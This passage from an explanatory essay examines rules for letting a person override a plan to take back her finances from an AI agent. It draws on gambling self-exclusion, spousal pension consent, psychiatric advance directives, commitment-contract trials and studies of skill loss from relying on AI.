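Campaigners against gambling harm told Eccles that it was too easy to leave, especially since 2024, when people became able to make statutory declarations online. A submission published by the Alliance for Gambling Reform proposed that the operator should not process an application to leave unless the counsellor or doctor separately supplied a written opinion that the person should be allowed to do so. The person would then need the professional's consent, not only a consultation. Eccles recommended that the government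 consider asking for more substantial evidence, but warned that making it harder to leave could discourage people from signing up.

He also recommended ending the exemption for people who had previously registered, because ACMA had seen significant harm among those who repeatedly joined and left. Maya might make the same mistake if she cancelled one handback plan and then made another with a weaker rule.

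### Spousal consent in American pensions

American pension law goes further than BetStop by giving a second person a veto. A retiring worker with a traditional pension can typically choose between a higher payment that stops at death and one about 10% lower that continues at half the rate for a surviving spouse. Since 1974 the law had made the second option the default for married workers, but a husband could switch to the first on his own. Women told Congress that some husbands had done this without consulting their wives, who were sometimes left unprepared when their husbands died, according to *Spousal Consent Form*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. For pensions starting after 1 January 1985, a married worker who wanted the higher payment needed the spouse's written consent, witnessed by a notary or a plan official.

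Aura (2002), in *Does the Balance of Power Within a Family Matter?*, estimated that the consent requirement raised the share of workers who kept the survivor's pension by about 7 percentage points. The survivor's pension was already the default, so the increase is evidence about the consent requirement itself. GAO's *Survivor Pension Benefits* reported that the share rose 15 points among married men after the requirement took effect, but that comparison over time may also reflect other changes.

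Spouses often agree to give up the benefit. As of 2010, 40% of married households receiving pensions had chosen to go without it, according to GAO. Many may have had a good reason, such as the wife having her own pension. The veto changed some decisions but still let couples give up the benefit, which is roughly what Maya would want from a co-signer.

A wife who refuses to sign, however, is protecting her own income. Maya's sister would be protecting a plan Maya made for herself and would lose nothing if it failed, so she may resist less firmly. The pension figures also can't show whether spouses could tell sensible requests from foolish ones. The requirement doesn't cover most newer plans. GAO's *Most Defined Contribution Plans Do Not Require Spousal Consent to Remove Funds* (2026) found that few 401(k)-type plans require a spouse's consent before a worker withdraws money, and that requiring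 it would involve trade-offs.

### Shame, collusion and absence

Many people would rather not involve anyone else. ACMA asked 119 users who knew they could name a support person why they hadn't. Of these, 45% considered gambling a private matter to deal with themselves, 34% didn't want to, and 30% were too embarrassed to ask. One man said in an interview that his wife already had enough to worry about.

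Household bills carry less stigma than gambling, but Maya's reason for an override may be private. If she is waiting for biopsy results and has told nobody in her family, she would have to choose between telling her sister and doing the accounts herself. Asking would then be at its most embarrassing, even though a good reason was supposed to make it less so. The company can help a little by telling her sister only that Maya has made a request and letting Maya explain. She might also prefer someone outside the family, such as an accountant. Some gamblers told ACMA's interviewers that they would find it easier to talk to someone they didn't know.

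Collusion is the opposite problem. Maya chooses the co-signer, so she can choose one who always agrees, which makes the rule no stricter than free cancellation. Her partner, who likes things as they are, would be an obvious candidate. Even a well-meaning co-signer may judge poorly if they have the same weakness. One BetStop user was worried about a friend's gambling and named him, hoping that the notice would prompt him to register too. The friend did, and chose a lifetime ban, but two gamblers could just as easily encourage each other to leave the register.

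A second person can also help Maya get round the plan without approving anything. Eccles found that some people on the register bet through an account in a spouse's or parent's name, or asked a friend to place bets for them. Similarly, no rule on Maya's agent would stop her partner from having his own agent pay the household bills.

The co-signer may also be out of reach. Suppose Maya can't reach her sister one time in five, and let p be the chance of an emergency. The plan is worth about 4.6 − 8.5p if the company treats silence as refusal, and about 3.4 − 4.5p if it treats silence as consent. Refusal is therefore the better default unless p is above 30%. But these figures hold only if her sister is no harder to reach in an emergency than on any other day. If their mother is in hospital, her sister is probably at the bedside with her phone off. At least one person who can approve an override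 should therefore be someone a family crisis would not affect.

### When the co-signer has power over Maya

Maya made the plan so that she would run her own affairs again, but a consent rule would require her to get her sister's permission to change it. That could replace her dependence on an AI with dependence on her sister. The sister's power as co-signer is limited, though, because consent applies only to overrides of the plan. By refusing consent, a hostile co-signer could force Maya to run her own finances or find other help, but could not stop her from taking control back.

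In a crisis, even that much power gives the co-signer leverage. A refusal during the worst emergency leaves Maya 14 worse off, and a co-signer who knows this could ask for a favour, or a say in how she spends her money, in return for consent. Schelling worried that people with power over someone else might use commitments in this way. A veto can also affect more than the decision it covers. Aura found that households subject to the American pension rule also increased their life insurance by about $5,000, roughly a quarter of the median amount they held. This fits a model in which the right to refuse gave wives more bargaining power in general. Congress wanted to strengthen wives' position, but Maya has no reason to give her co-signer the same advantage.

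A person Maya depends on for money or a home is therefore a bad choice. Her partner might also pressure her to request an override and then approve it himself.

People can also use self-restraint schemes to restrain someone else. BetStop's operator has investigated cases of people putting others on the register without their consent. An AI company that offers a consent rule should check privately with Maya that she chose both the rule and the co-signer.

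### Several co-signers, expiring vetoes and replacement under notice

Maya could name several co-signers and require only some of them to agree. The results below assume that each co-signer has the same error rates as her sister and judges independently.

| Who has to agree | Impulsive requests approved | Genuine requests refused | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One co-signer | 30% | 10% | 4.2 − 5.6p |
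| Either of two | 51% | 1% | 2.9 − 3.1p |
| Both of two | 9% | 19% | 5.5 − 8.1p |
| Any two of three | 22% | 3% | 4.7 − 5.1p |

Having two co-signers reduces one error but increases the other. Requiring two out of three reduces both, and makes the rule better than a week's notice once p is above about 9%. It also means that no single person can extort Maya by withholding consent, successfully collude with her or block her request by losing a phone. But three relatives who discuss every request in the family group chat are hardly independent, so a sister, a colleague and an accountant would be a better mix. Maya would also have to share her affairs with three people instead of one.

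Another remedy is to put a time limit on the veto. If Maya's sister refuses or does not reply, the request could take effect a week later anyway, provided that Maya still wants it. Her sister's consent would only release Maya sooner. The sums for 1 June would not change, because a refusal still means that Maya has to take over that day. But if Maya's values had changed, her sister could hold her to the old plan for a week at most. The drawback is that the rule has the weaknesses of a waiting period, including the risk that Maya ignores the bills until the agent returns.

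The release rule is most useful if Maya and her sister agree in January what counts as an emergency. If the list is short, such as a serious illness or a death in the family, her sister will find it easier to refuse anything else. In the earlier table, when the co-signer approved 10% of impulsive requests instead of 30%, the threshold at which the co-signer beats a week's notice fell from 12.5% to 4.5%.

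Maya must also be able to replace a co-signer, since people fall out, move away and die. ACMA's *Interactive Gambling (National Self-exclusion Register) Register Rules 2022* let either the gambler or the support person end the arrangement. The operator must make the change as soon as practicable and tell the person removed. A gambler could therefore remove his wife as his support person on Monday and apply to leave the register on Tuesday. She would be told that he had removed her, which is itself a warning, but not that he had applied to leave.

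That would be too weak a safeguard for a co-signer. Maya could replace her sister with a more obliging friend on the evening of 1 June and cancel the handback that night. A replacement should therefore take effect only after a delay, perhaps 30 days, and the outgoing co-signer should get notice when the delay begins. Maya would then have to arrange the swap by early May, weeks before the evening's work, when she would have little reason to want a more lenient co-signer.

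Her sister, however, should be free to resign at once, as BetStop's support people are. Until a successor took over, Maya could still cancel, but only with the ordinary week's notice. If the relationship turned abusive, 30 days would be a long time to wait for a replacement, but with a one-week limit on the veto, her sister could delay any request by at most a week.

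## Changing the plan only in a calm state

Rules that require a waiting period, a fee or a co-signer let Maya ask for an override in any mood. A stricter view is that a change to the plan should count only if she makes it in a calm state, because her condition when she decides matters more than how long she waits or who agrees with her. If she asks while exhausted, angry or frightened, nothing should happen until she has recovered and asks again.

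### The hot-cold empathy gap

This position draws on the hot-cold empathy gap, the economist George Loewenstein's term for how people in one emotional or physical state misjudge what they will want in another. Hot states include hunger, pain and anger, and a cold state is a calm one.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen demonstrated the gap in *Predicting Hunger* (1998) by offering employees of firms in Amsterdam a free snack for the following week. The employees could choose a healthy snack, such as fruit, or an unhealthy one, such as a chocolate bar. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when people are usually hungry. They also knew at which of those two times the snack would arrive.

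| Share choosing an unhealthy snack | Snack arrives when they will be hungry | Snack arrives when they will be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Employees could reasonably order a different snack for a hungry afternoon than for the hour after lunch. But being hungry when they chose also raised the share choosing an unhealthy snack, by 22 percentage points for the afternoon (first column) and 16 for after lunch (second column). That hunger should have made no difference, because they would not eat the snack for a week. When the researchers returned a week later and let people choose again, they picked unhealthy snacks far more often than they had in advance.

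Present bias gives Maya a reason to put the handback off for a week, but it doesn't explain why she might cancel the plan for good. A gap similar to the one for hunger could explain this, though dreading an evening of accounts is not the same as being hungry. On a tired evening, she may assume that the bills will always feel this unbearable and cancel the plan.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt Maya's judgment when she is calm. People who had just eaten underestimated how much they would want a chocolate bar when hungry. Maya, rested in January, may likewise underestimate how unpleasant the takeover will be and make a plan that is too hard for her to follow.

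### How a self-binding directive works

Psychiatry has the most developed version of a calm-state rule. People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania and depression, often with long periods of good health in between. During mania they may hardly sleep, spend heavily and see no reason to accept treatment. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) explained that the law allows compulsory hospital care only when there is a risk of significant harm to health, and that social and financial damage often happens before then. Once patients recover, they may regret that nobody stepped in sooner.

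With a self-binding directive, a patient can ask for help before she reaches that bar. While she is well, she describes the signs that an episode is starting, consents to hospital admission or medication, and tells staff to go ahead even if she refuses at the time. The directive is a form of Ulysses contract, usually meant to apply when she has lost the capacity to decide.

The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) describes the current requirements. The patient must be at least 16 and must write the directive in consultation with the professional treating her, and an independent doctor must assess her capacity. The directive has to describe the circumstances that call for treatment, the treatment itself, the longest time it may last and the conditions for ending it. If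 those circumstances arise and she refuses the treatment, staff need authorisation from a court to give it.

American states that allow such directives rely more on clinicians. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Mental Health Advance Directives*, two professionals, at least one with psychiatric training, can find that a patient lacks capacity. The patient can ask for a court to decide instead. She has capacity if she can understand the proposed treatment, its risks and benefits and the alternatives, and can communicate a decision. An unwise refusal is not enough to show that she lacks capacity. If nobody completes the assessment within 48 hours of a request, the law treats her as having capacity.

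Under Virginia's *Health Care Decisions Act*, removing a patient's authority over her care generally requires the attending physician and a second clinician to certify that she cannot make an informed decision. They must renew this finding at least every 180 days while treatment continues, but a single physician can restore her authority at any time by declaring that she has regained capacity.

### When a patient can revoke a directive

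In *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy*, Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues compared the rules in 11 jurisdictions and found large differences. The table lists their findings on the Netherlands and Germany alongside the two American statutes.

| Place | How a patient revokes a directive | If she objects during an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | In writing | A court can authorise the treatment she agreed to earlier |
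| Virginia | In writing, by destroying the document or by saying so, but only while she understands what she is doing | Her representative can approve treatment if the directive explicitly allows it |
| Washington State | In writing | Once she lacks capacity, she can revoke only if she reserved that right in advance |
| Germany | No formal requirements | Doctors need the ordinary legal grounds for involuntary treatment |

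In Virginia, a patient's protest revokes her directive only if she is capable of revoking it. If she wants her representative to be able to override a later protest, a clinician who knows her must attest, when she makes the directive, that she understands what she is agreeing to.

Washington requires every patient to choose in advance whether she can revoke the directive while she lacks capacity. The Washington State Legislature's form warns that patients who keep this right may not get treatment they want. Even if a patient gives it up, hospital staff must discharge her if she asks to leave and takes some action to show that she means it, and they may not restrain her. They can keep her only if she meets the separate legal criteria for detention. The directive also cannot authorize more than 14 days in hospital in any 21-day period.

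A looser rule is workable in Germany because directives there mainly record treatment that patients do not want. Gloeckler and colleagues think it makes sense to let patients easily change their minds and accept help. In the Netherlands and Washington, people use directives to consent in advance to treatment they expect to refuse later, so easy revocation would defeat the purpose. How strict the rule is depends on the direction of the change. Likewise, Maya can take back control at will but cannot freely extend the AI's authority.

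### What people with bipolar disorder think

The largest study of patients' views, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), analysed responses from 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a British online survey in late 2017. Of these, 77% thought it was a good idea for a care plan to stand even if its author no longer agreed with it during an episode, 13% were undecided and 10% were against.

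Of the 565 people who gave usable written reasons, 82% supported such directives. Among supporters, 89% said illness distorted their thinking. Many described a clear shift that they recognised from earlier episodes, and some said they became a different person. Fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment sooner. One supporter, who had given staff permission to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

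Sixty-five of the 565 rejected the idea. About half of them raised practical problems, such as a directive becoming out of date. Forty per cent argued that their thinking during an episode was still valid, and the same share objected that overruling them would violate their rights or disrespect them. One said that mania made them happy and productive and that their depressions did far more damage. Another had a controlling family and was afraid of being held to a plan forever.

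The charity Bipolar UK emailed the survey to about 20,000 people on its mailing list, and only 5.6% completed it or a parallel version for carers. The question also began with a statement that some people thought the idea was good, which may have encouraged agreement. The 77% is therefore a poor estimate of support among all people with bipolar disorder. The reasons supporters gave are more useful, because they show that supporters were mostly thinking of a severe and recognisable change in their ability to decide, rather than a bad mood.

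### Directives in practice

van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients who had directives, 13 professionals who had worked with them and one policy expert. Most were positive, though people who had chosen to make or support a directive were always likely to be. Their complaints were mainly about how the system worked.

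Delay was the most serious problem. An episode can develop within days, but according to Scholten and colleagues, court authorisation can take more than four weeks. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient who everyone, including the court, agreed needed treatment immediately, but the authorisation did not arrive within the expected three days. Another patient had used her directive to request medication as soon as she entered hospital, but the ward did not learn of it for a week.

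It could also be hard to tell when a directive applied. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she was unsure where ordinary excitement ended and mania began. Another patient's sister rang staff to warn that the patient was becoming ill. Staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks the sister had clearly been proved right.

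For *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 patients, relatives and professionals in Germany and held a discussion with five researchers. Participants worried that a psychiatrist might misjudge a patient's capacity, and suggested that a second, independent psychiatrist should also assess it. One professional feared that a relative might produce the directive during a family quarrel and say it was time to apply it. Germany has no specific law on self-binding directives, and none of the participants could have used one under German law, so their concerns were about a hypothetical system.

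*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, February 2026) gives the first detailed account of a directive before, during and after an episode. It follows a British woman in her fifties, given the name Jessica, who was about to start a new job. She wanted early treatment if she became manic, so that she would not lose the job. At the first meeting to complete the document, the others noticed that she was in low spirits and struggling to imagine recovering. She could still make decisions, but they postponed the meeting until she felt better.

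When Jessica later began to relapse, she stood by the document. As the mania grew worse, she rejected it and said she had written it while depressed. This was partly true, but the document included a note in her own words that her thinking had cleared, as well as a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity. Doctors detained her under the ordinary mental health law, since such directives are not binding under English law. Almost a year later, she said they had been right to follow the wishes she had expressed when well.

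Jessica's case supports the idea that people can predict, while calm, what they will say in a crisis and still want it overruled. But the researchers chose her case partly because it captured the experience so clearly, and one patient's approval is weak evidence of how others would feel. The case also shows how easily staff can overlook a plan. Jessica dealt with at least 13 professionals during the crisis, and only two used her document, both of whom had worked in a team involved in the project.

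### Why a capacity test would not help Maya

On 1 June Maya is tired but not ill. She knows what the accounts involve, what she gains by taking them over and what will happen if the agent carries on. She would easily pass the tests used in Washington and Virginia. A rule that blocked overrides only from people who lacked capacity would therefore allow almost all impulsive overrides. With a beta of 0.5, the plan would be worth 0 to her, the same as when she can cancel at will.

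The test would harm Maya in the few cases where she failed it. If she had a high fever and was too confused to understand the message about the handback, the rule would reject her override and put her in charge of her bills on a day when she could not manage them. She would lose help, whereas a patient who lacks capacity gets treatment under her directive.

The company could reject overrides from anyone who merely seemed tired or upset. But Maya could easily say she felt fine, and tiredness is a weak reason to overrule a competent adult, whatever authority her earlier plan has.

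A good mood would not remove her present bias either. On 1 June, taking over is worth −2 to her however cheerful she is, because the work falls that day. In March the handback is still months away, but an argument with the bank might make her want nothing more to do with money. She needs to decide when she is calm and the chore is not due soon. Procedural rules can ensure this without anyone assessing her state of mind.

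### Review dates set in advance

In January, Maya could schedule a review for the morning of Saturday 2 May, 30 days before the handback, because she is usually rested on Saturdays. At the review, she could keep, change or cancel the plan without giving a reason or asking anyone.

On that morning the work is still a month away. As in the earlier test of a distant handback, she keeps the plan if she still values control (+3) and cancels if she has come to care less about it (−1). She would make the same choices whether her beta was 0.3 or 0.9, whereas choosing the right amount of friction required knowing how biased she was.

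A waiting period has the same advantage if Maya thinks to give notice in time. She may not, since nothing happens in late May to remind her. A review prompts her on a day when she is likely to judge the plan well, rather than when the work is due, as the handback message does.

But if she could change the plan only at reviews, it would be locked between them. In the earlier example with a 1% daily chance of an emergency, a plan that she could not change during the last 30 days was worth about 0.8, compared with 4.6 for one she could change with a week's notice. She should therefore keep the right to change the plan after the review by giving a week's notice.

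She also needs a way to move a review if she is ill or upset that day, as Jessica's team moved their meeting. But the new date should be at least a week before the handback, and if she misses it, the plan should go ahead unless she gives notice. Otherwise she could avoid the plan by repeatedly rescheduling the review.

Under Washington's law, a patient with capacity can refuse a treatment that her directive provides for without revoking the directive, which still applies the next time. Similarly, postponing the handback because of an emergency should leave Maya's plan in place, with a new handback date and a new review before it. If she wanted to cancel the whole plan, she would have to do so separately, after the crisis.

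No trial has tested whether fixed review dates improve decisions like Maya's. Dutch patients and professionals worried about directives that nobody had updated, which is a reason to schedule reviews but does not show that they work. Legal schedules do not show this either. India makes people wait three months before replacing a psychiatric directive, but Gloeckler and colleagues question whether that is fair, because directives about physical illness have no such wait.

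The evidence for deciding early is stronger. The Amsterdam employees chose healthier snacks a week ahead than on the day, and students in the lottery experiment were more patient when both prizes were further away. But in the experiment with tables of zeros, committing an hour ahead made little difference. An early review will probably help people with a strong present bias but may do little for people with a mild one.

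### Showing Maya her earlier reasons

At the review, the agent can show Maya what she wrote in January about why she wanted control back. Some of the people van Melle and colleagues interviewed thought directives worked partly in this way, because reminding patients of their own wishes could persuade them to accept treatment voluntarily. German participants hoped for the same effect. Nobody has measured how often it happens, and patients who can be persuaded may be less ill to begin with.

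Jessica's case suggests that timing matters. Her document still made sense to her when the relapse began, but not when she was fully manic. Maya's change of mood is far milder, but she may also find her January reasons more convincing at a review in May than on 1 June, when she is trying to get out of the evening's work.

The reasons should be specific enough for her to check. With a reason like "I want to be able to spot a wrong charge myself", she can ask whether she still wants this and whether she could do it now. A vaguer reason, such as "I want to be more independent", will sound right or hollow depending on her mood.

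A single statement from January may also come from a hot state. In June Maya might say that she made the plan in a burst of New Year enthusiasm, and she might be right. If she briefly reviewed the plan on an ordinary weekend in March and confirmed her reasons, she would find it harder to dismiss them later as a passing mood.

### A short trial before deciding

People with bipolar disorder often write their directives from experience. One Dutch patient told van Melle and colleagues that she had learned more each time she became ill and could describe her wishes in greater detail. Maya has never been through a handback, so her enthusiasm in January and her dread in June are both partly based on guesses. Before the May review, she could try some of the work, such as paying one bill and checking a week of transactions.

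Suppose she cannot tell whether the takeover will be a burden of 10 or 20, and thinks the two equally likely. On average the handback is worth 16 − 15 = 1, so without a trial she leaves the plan in place. If a trial reveals the true burden, she can keep the plan when it is 10 and cancel when it is 20:

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3

The trial is therefore worth 2 to her from the long-run perspective, before counting the effort it takes. But the effort is immediate, and with a beta of 0.5 she values the later gain at only 1, so she will do the trial only if its burden is below 1, about a tenth of the burden of an ordinary takeover.

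The same limit applies if she has to complete a trial before she can cancel. If control is now worth 8 to her, cancelling at the review looks only 1 better than keeping the plan. A longer trial would hold her to a plan she no longer wants.

None of the directive studies tested a trial like this, so the case for it rests on the empathy gap and on patients' accounts of learning from experience. A small sample of the work can mislead Maya, since paying one bill is easier than changing a dozen passwords, so the trial should include some of the tasks she dreads. She should then wait a day before deciding, because she might give too much weight to an hour of tedious work she has just finished. In the Amsterdam experiment, hungry employees made a similar mistake when they ordered too many chocolate bars for a time when they would be full.

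## Whether people choose the right rule, and whom it traps

Maya will probably have to choose her override rule herself, in January, before she knows what June will be like. There is a good case for leaving the choice to her. She knows her habits, her family and her bills better than any company does, and a strict rule is easier to justify if she asked for it. But to choose well, she has to predict how strongly she will want to cancel, which naive people by definition misjudge.

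Suppose Maya foresees only part of her present bias. Her beta on 1 June will be 0.5, but in January she expects it to be 0.7. At 0.7, taking over on the day would be worth +1.2 and postponing by a week +3.5, so she concludes that any friction above 2.3 will stop her from postponing. She chooses 2.5. On 1 June, taking over is actually worth −2, while postponing is worth 2.5 before friction and 0 after it, so she accepts the friction and postpones. As in the earlier example of friction that was too weak, she keeps accepting the friction and never takes over.

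### Penalties that savers set for themselves

The Philippine savers who paid penalties they had chosen themselves were in much the same position. They took part in a trial that the economist Anett John ran at a rural bank. Bank staff helped people on low incomes plan how to save for a coming expense, such as school fees, then offered 423 of them an account that made the plan binding. Clients had to deposit a fixed sum every week or fortnight. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account, gave a penalty to charity and returned the rest of their savings. Clients could set any penalty of at least 150 or 250 pesos, depending on their savings goal.

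Of the 114 people who opened an account, 80% chose the lowest penalty allowed and 55% defaulted, typically losing about a day's wage. Yet the average result looks like a success, because the offer raised bank savings by 429 pesos, almost three times the increase from a locked account similar to the one Ashraf and colleagues tested.

John thinks many of the defaulters had underestimated how large a penalty they would need. Bad luck does not explain the defaults well, since emergencies would have struck throughout the savings period, but 35 of the 63 defaulters never made another deposit after the first. In her data, present-biased people who reported little temptation were more likely to sign up, while those who reported strong temptation tended not to. The evidence on motives is suggestive at best, and much less certain than the losses, because the temptation measure came from a hypothetical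 question about restaurant vouchers.

The other 51 clients completed their plans, and two thirds of them signed up for a second round. The account therefore helped one group and cost the other money, and the bank could not easily have told the two groups apart when they first signed up.

### Why signing up is a poor sign of self-knowledge

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested whether people who choose commitment know that they need it. They asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made a set number of visits or more in the next four weeks. Someone who trusted their future self would have no reason to take the conditional offer, but 64% took it when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16.

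The researchers also offered members $80 on condition that they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. Nearly half of those who had committed to going more also committed to going less, with the same threshold for both. Carrera and colleagues checked and found that people had not simply confused the two offers. They concluded that people often misjudge what such contracts are worth to them, or like to say yes, although economists would usually read acceptance of the first offer as a sign that people know they need a push.

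Members expected to come 11.5 times in four weeks without any reward but came 7.2 times. When the researchers showed people their past attendance and told them that members tend to overestimate how often they will come, the share who chose to commit to more visits was 8 percentage points lower. Showing people only their past attendance had not changed their forecasts. To help Maya choose, an agent should therefore tell her how many handbacks she has cancelled before and that people usually expect to do better next time.

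The 12-visit contract raised attendance by about 3.5 visits among those who wanted it, but 35% of people who took up a contract missed their target and lost the $80. Carrera and colleagues estimated that people who took the contracts were $8 to $19 worse off on average, depending on the target, even after counting the health benefits. These figures rely on a model in which the average member has a beta of 0.55 but believes it is 0.84. In the same model, paying everyone for each visit did more good for the same increase in attendance, because the contracts did not particularly attract the people who most needed help with self-control.

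### Why few people buy commitment

Both trials offered people a ready-made contract. Outside such experiments, few people seek one out. Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower" and gives three reasons why it is rare. One is the loss of flexibility described earlier, which can outweigh the gain even for someone who fully understands their own bias. Another is partial naivety. A person whose beta is 0.7 but who expects it to be 0.85 underestimates how much they will procrastinate, and so sees less reason to prevent it.

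The third reason is that setting up a contract takes money and effort. In Laibson's example of a task that takes $20 of effort on average, most of the demand for commitment disappears if the setup takes the equivalent of $5, even among sophisticated people. For someone who expects a beta of 0.85, $3.53 is enough to deter them, unless the effort the task takes varies enormously from day to day. Sophisticated people gain little from a contract because they lose little by procrastinating, and naive people don't realise how much they will lose.

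Laibson thinks commitments might attract people if they took almost no money or effort to set up. An override rule in an AI product would be a setting that Maya could switch on in seconds, so many more people might choose a strict rule than have ever bought a commitment contract. Given the gym results, some of them would choose it by mistake.

### How people weaken their own rules

Maya may also choose a sensible rule and then relax it. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, followed users of HabitLab, a browser extension that makes distracting websites harder to use. Users could choose no intervention or one of three levels of difficulty, from easy (such as an on-screen timer) to hard (such as a countdown that closes the page). When they installed the extension, "no intervention" was the least popular choice. The extension asked them again when they visited the sites they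 wanted to use less. Among the 1,240 people who answered at least 200 times, 73% chose no intervention by the 200th answer.

Another 644 users could also choose whether the software would next ask them on their next visit or after an hour, a day or a week. The most common choice was to have no intervention for now and be asked again on the next visit. Someone who only wanted to be left alone would have chosen a week. These users seemed to expect to return to a stricter setting soon, but people who had settled into choosing no intervention rarely did. The naive Maya likewise postpones her handback a week at a time.

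Kovacs and colleagues suggest that people wanted a break without feeling they had given up. They also mention more innocent explanations, that someone might have installed the extension to meet a deadline that had since passed or might have found the question itself a useful reminder. The 73% excludes people who uninstalled the extension before answering 200 times.

In a separate experiment with 1,108 users, people who saw the question on a quarter of their visits were about 22% less likely to drop out at any given time than those who saw it on every visit. This suggests that one or two review dates would suit Maya better than a weekly message asking whether she still wants the plan.

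### How much freedom a good rule leaves

If Maya cannot fully trust her judgement in either January or June, she has to decide how much to leave to each. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, solved a version of this problem for saving. In their model, a person divides a fixed budget between spending now, c, and spending later, k. Just before she decides, she learns how badly she needs the money now. Call this need θ. Nobody else can observe it. Her earlier self wants to maximise the average of

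θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W are the satisfaction she gets from spending now and later. When the time comes, present bias makes her maximise θU(c) + βW(k) instead. The earlier self cannot make the rule depend on θ, but she can remove some of the options in advance.

Amador and colleagues proved that the best set of options always includes a minimum level of saving that binds the people with the greatest need. A biased person with need θ spends exactly as much as an unbiased person with need θ/β. If θ/β is higher than any possible need, no real need justifies that much spending, so ruling it out does no harm. The best cut-off is lower still, at the need θₚ where θₚ/β equals the average need among people with needs of θₚ or more.

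Suppose that needs are equally likely to fall anywhere from half the average to one and a half times the average. The formula then gives these results:

| Beta | Need at which the minimum starts to bind | Share of people it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 times the average | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0.81 times the average | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 times the average | 100% |

At a beta of 0.5, the best rule requires everyone to save the same amount. Most people can choose freely only at a beta of 0.9.

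A minimum with complete freedom above it is the best rule only if the probability density of needs does not fall too steeply as need increases. The elasticity of that density must be at least −(2 − β)/(1 − β), which is −3 for a beta of 0.5. If needs cluster at a few levels, a more complicated rule can do better, perhaps by removing some of the middle options or penalizing them.

For Maya, the nearest equivalent of minimum saving is a cap on delay. She could move the handback to any date up to the cap without explanation, but no later. The comparison is loose, because saving can vary by degree, while an evening's accounts are mostly either done or not done. The planner in the model also knows beta, which the savers and gym members seem to have misjudged. The basic model covers a single shock, whereas a move abroad changes Maya's situation permanently. Halac and Yared extended the approach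 to lasting shocks in an earlier paper on government budgets.

*Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2020) models a government setting savings rules for a whole population of people whose needs change unpredictably and who give too much weight to the present. Two accounts, one completely open and one completely locked, came close to the best possible system. Maya could similarly make it impossible to cancel her plan to take back one part of her finances, such as checking transactions, while remaining free to cancel the rest.

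### Whom a strict rule traps

Any cap will bind some people who have good reason to go beyond it, most obviously those whose circumstances have changed. If Maya moves abroad and control is worth only 2 to her, a forced handback leaves her with 2 − 10 = −8.

People can also stay trapped without complaining. In John's trial, the bank offered some savers an account that blocked withdrawals, and 39 of them locked their money until they reached a target amount, with no end date. Only two reached it during the study. About 85% never made a second deposit, so their opening balance stayed locked until they saved the rest or the bank's fees for dormant accounts used it up.

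The account had much the same emergency exceptions as the one Ashraf and colleagues tested. Again, nobody used them in six months, although 45% of the people John surveyed reported at least one emergency in that time. Some of those emergencies, such as a business doing badly, were not on the bank's list, and people with small balances may not have thought the paperwork worthwhile. Still, the result gives a bank or an AI company less reason to assume that nobody needed an exception because nobody used it. BetStop's early cancellation rate of around 2% is just as hard to interpret.

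Penalties also trap people who fail anyway and have to pay, as the defaulting savers did. A lock or a waiting period at least does not charge people for failing.

Finally, some people can no longer do the task. Maya managed her own bills before January, but five months without practice might raise the burden of taking over from 10 to 13. The handback is still worth 16 − 13 = 3 from the long-run perspective. But on the day, taking over looks worth −13 + 8 = −5, and postponing looks worth 0.5 × (15 − 13) = +1. It now takes a friction of more than 6 to stop a naive Maya from postponing, so the earlier 5 is no longer enough. If the burden rises to 17, holding her to the plan does her more harm than good.

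### How much skill people lose by relying on AI

Experiments show that relying on AI can make people worse at working alone, at least in the short run. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave Americans fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant, and then took the assistant away. In their second experiment, with 585 people, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group.

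The drop came mainly from the 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while the control group skipped 7%. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Because participants chose how to use the AI, part of this gap may reflect existing differences between them. The skipping is more worrying for Maya, because giving up is more likely to make her plan fail than being unable to add.

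*Vibe Coding* (2026) describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers worked with a programming library. Those with AI help scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz straight afterwards. But the engineers were learning something new, whereas Maya would be returning to something she used to do.

The best-known evidence about experienced people comes from four Polish medical centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 doctors there found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that other measures, such as the number of adenomas per colonoscopy,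 did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, calls that study's findings a reassuring signal.

Research on calculators is another reason to be cautious about predicting skill loss. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses in which students who used calculators improved their mathematical skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) concludes that the recent experiments do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. A handback plan should allow for the possibility of such loss, but the evidence does not show how much harder Maya would find her bills after five months of delegation.

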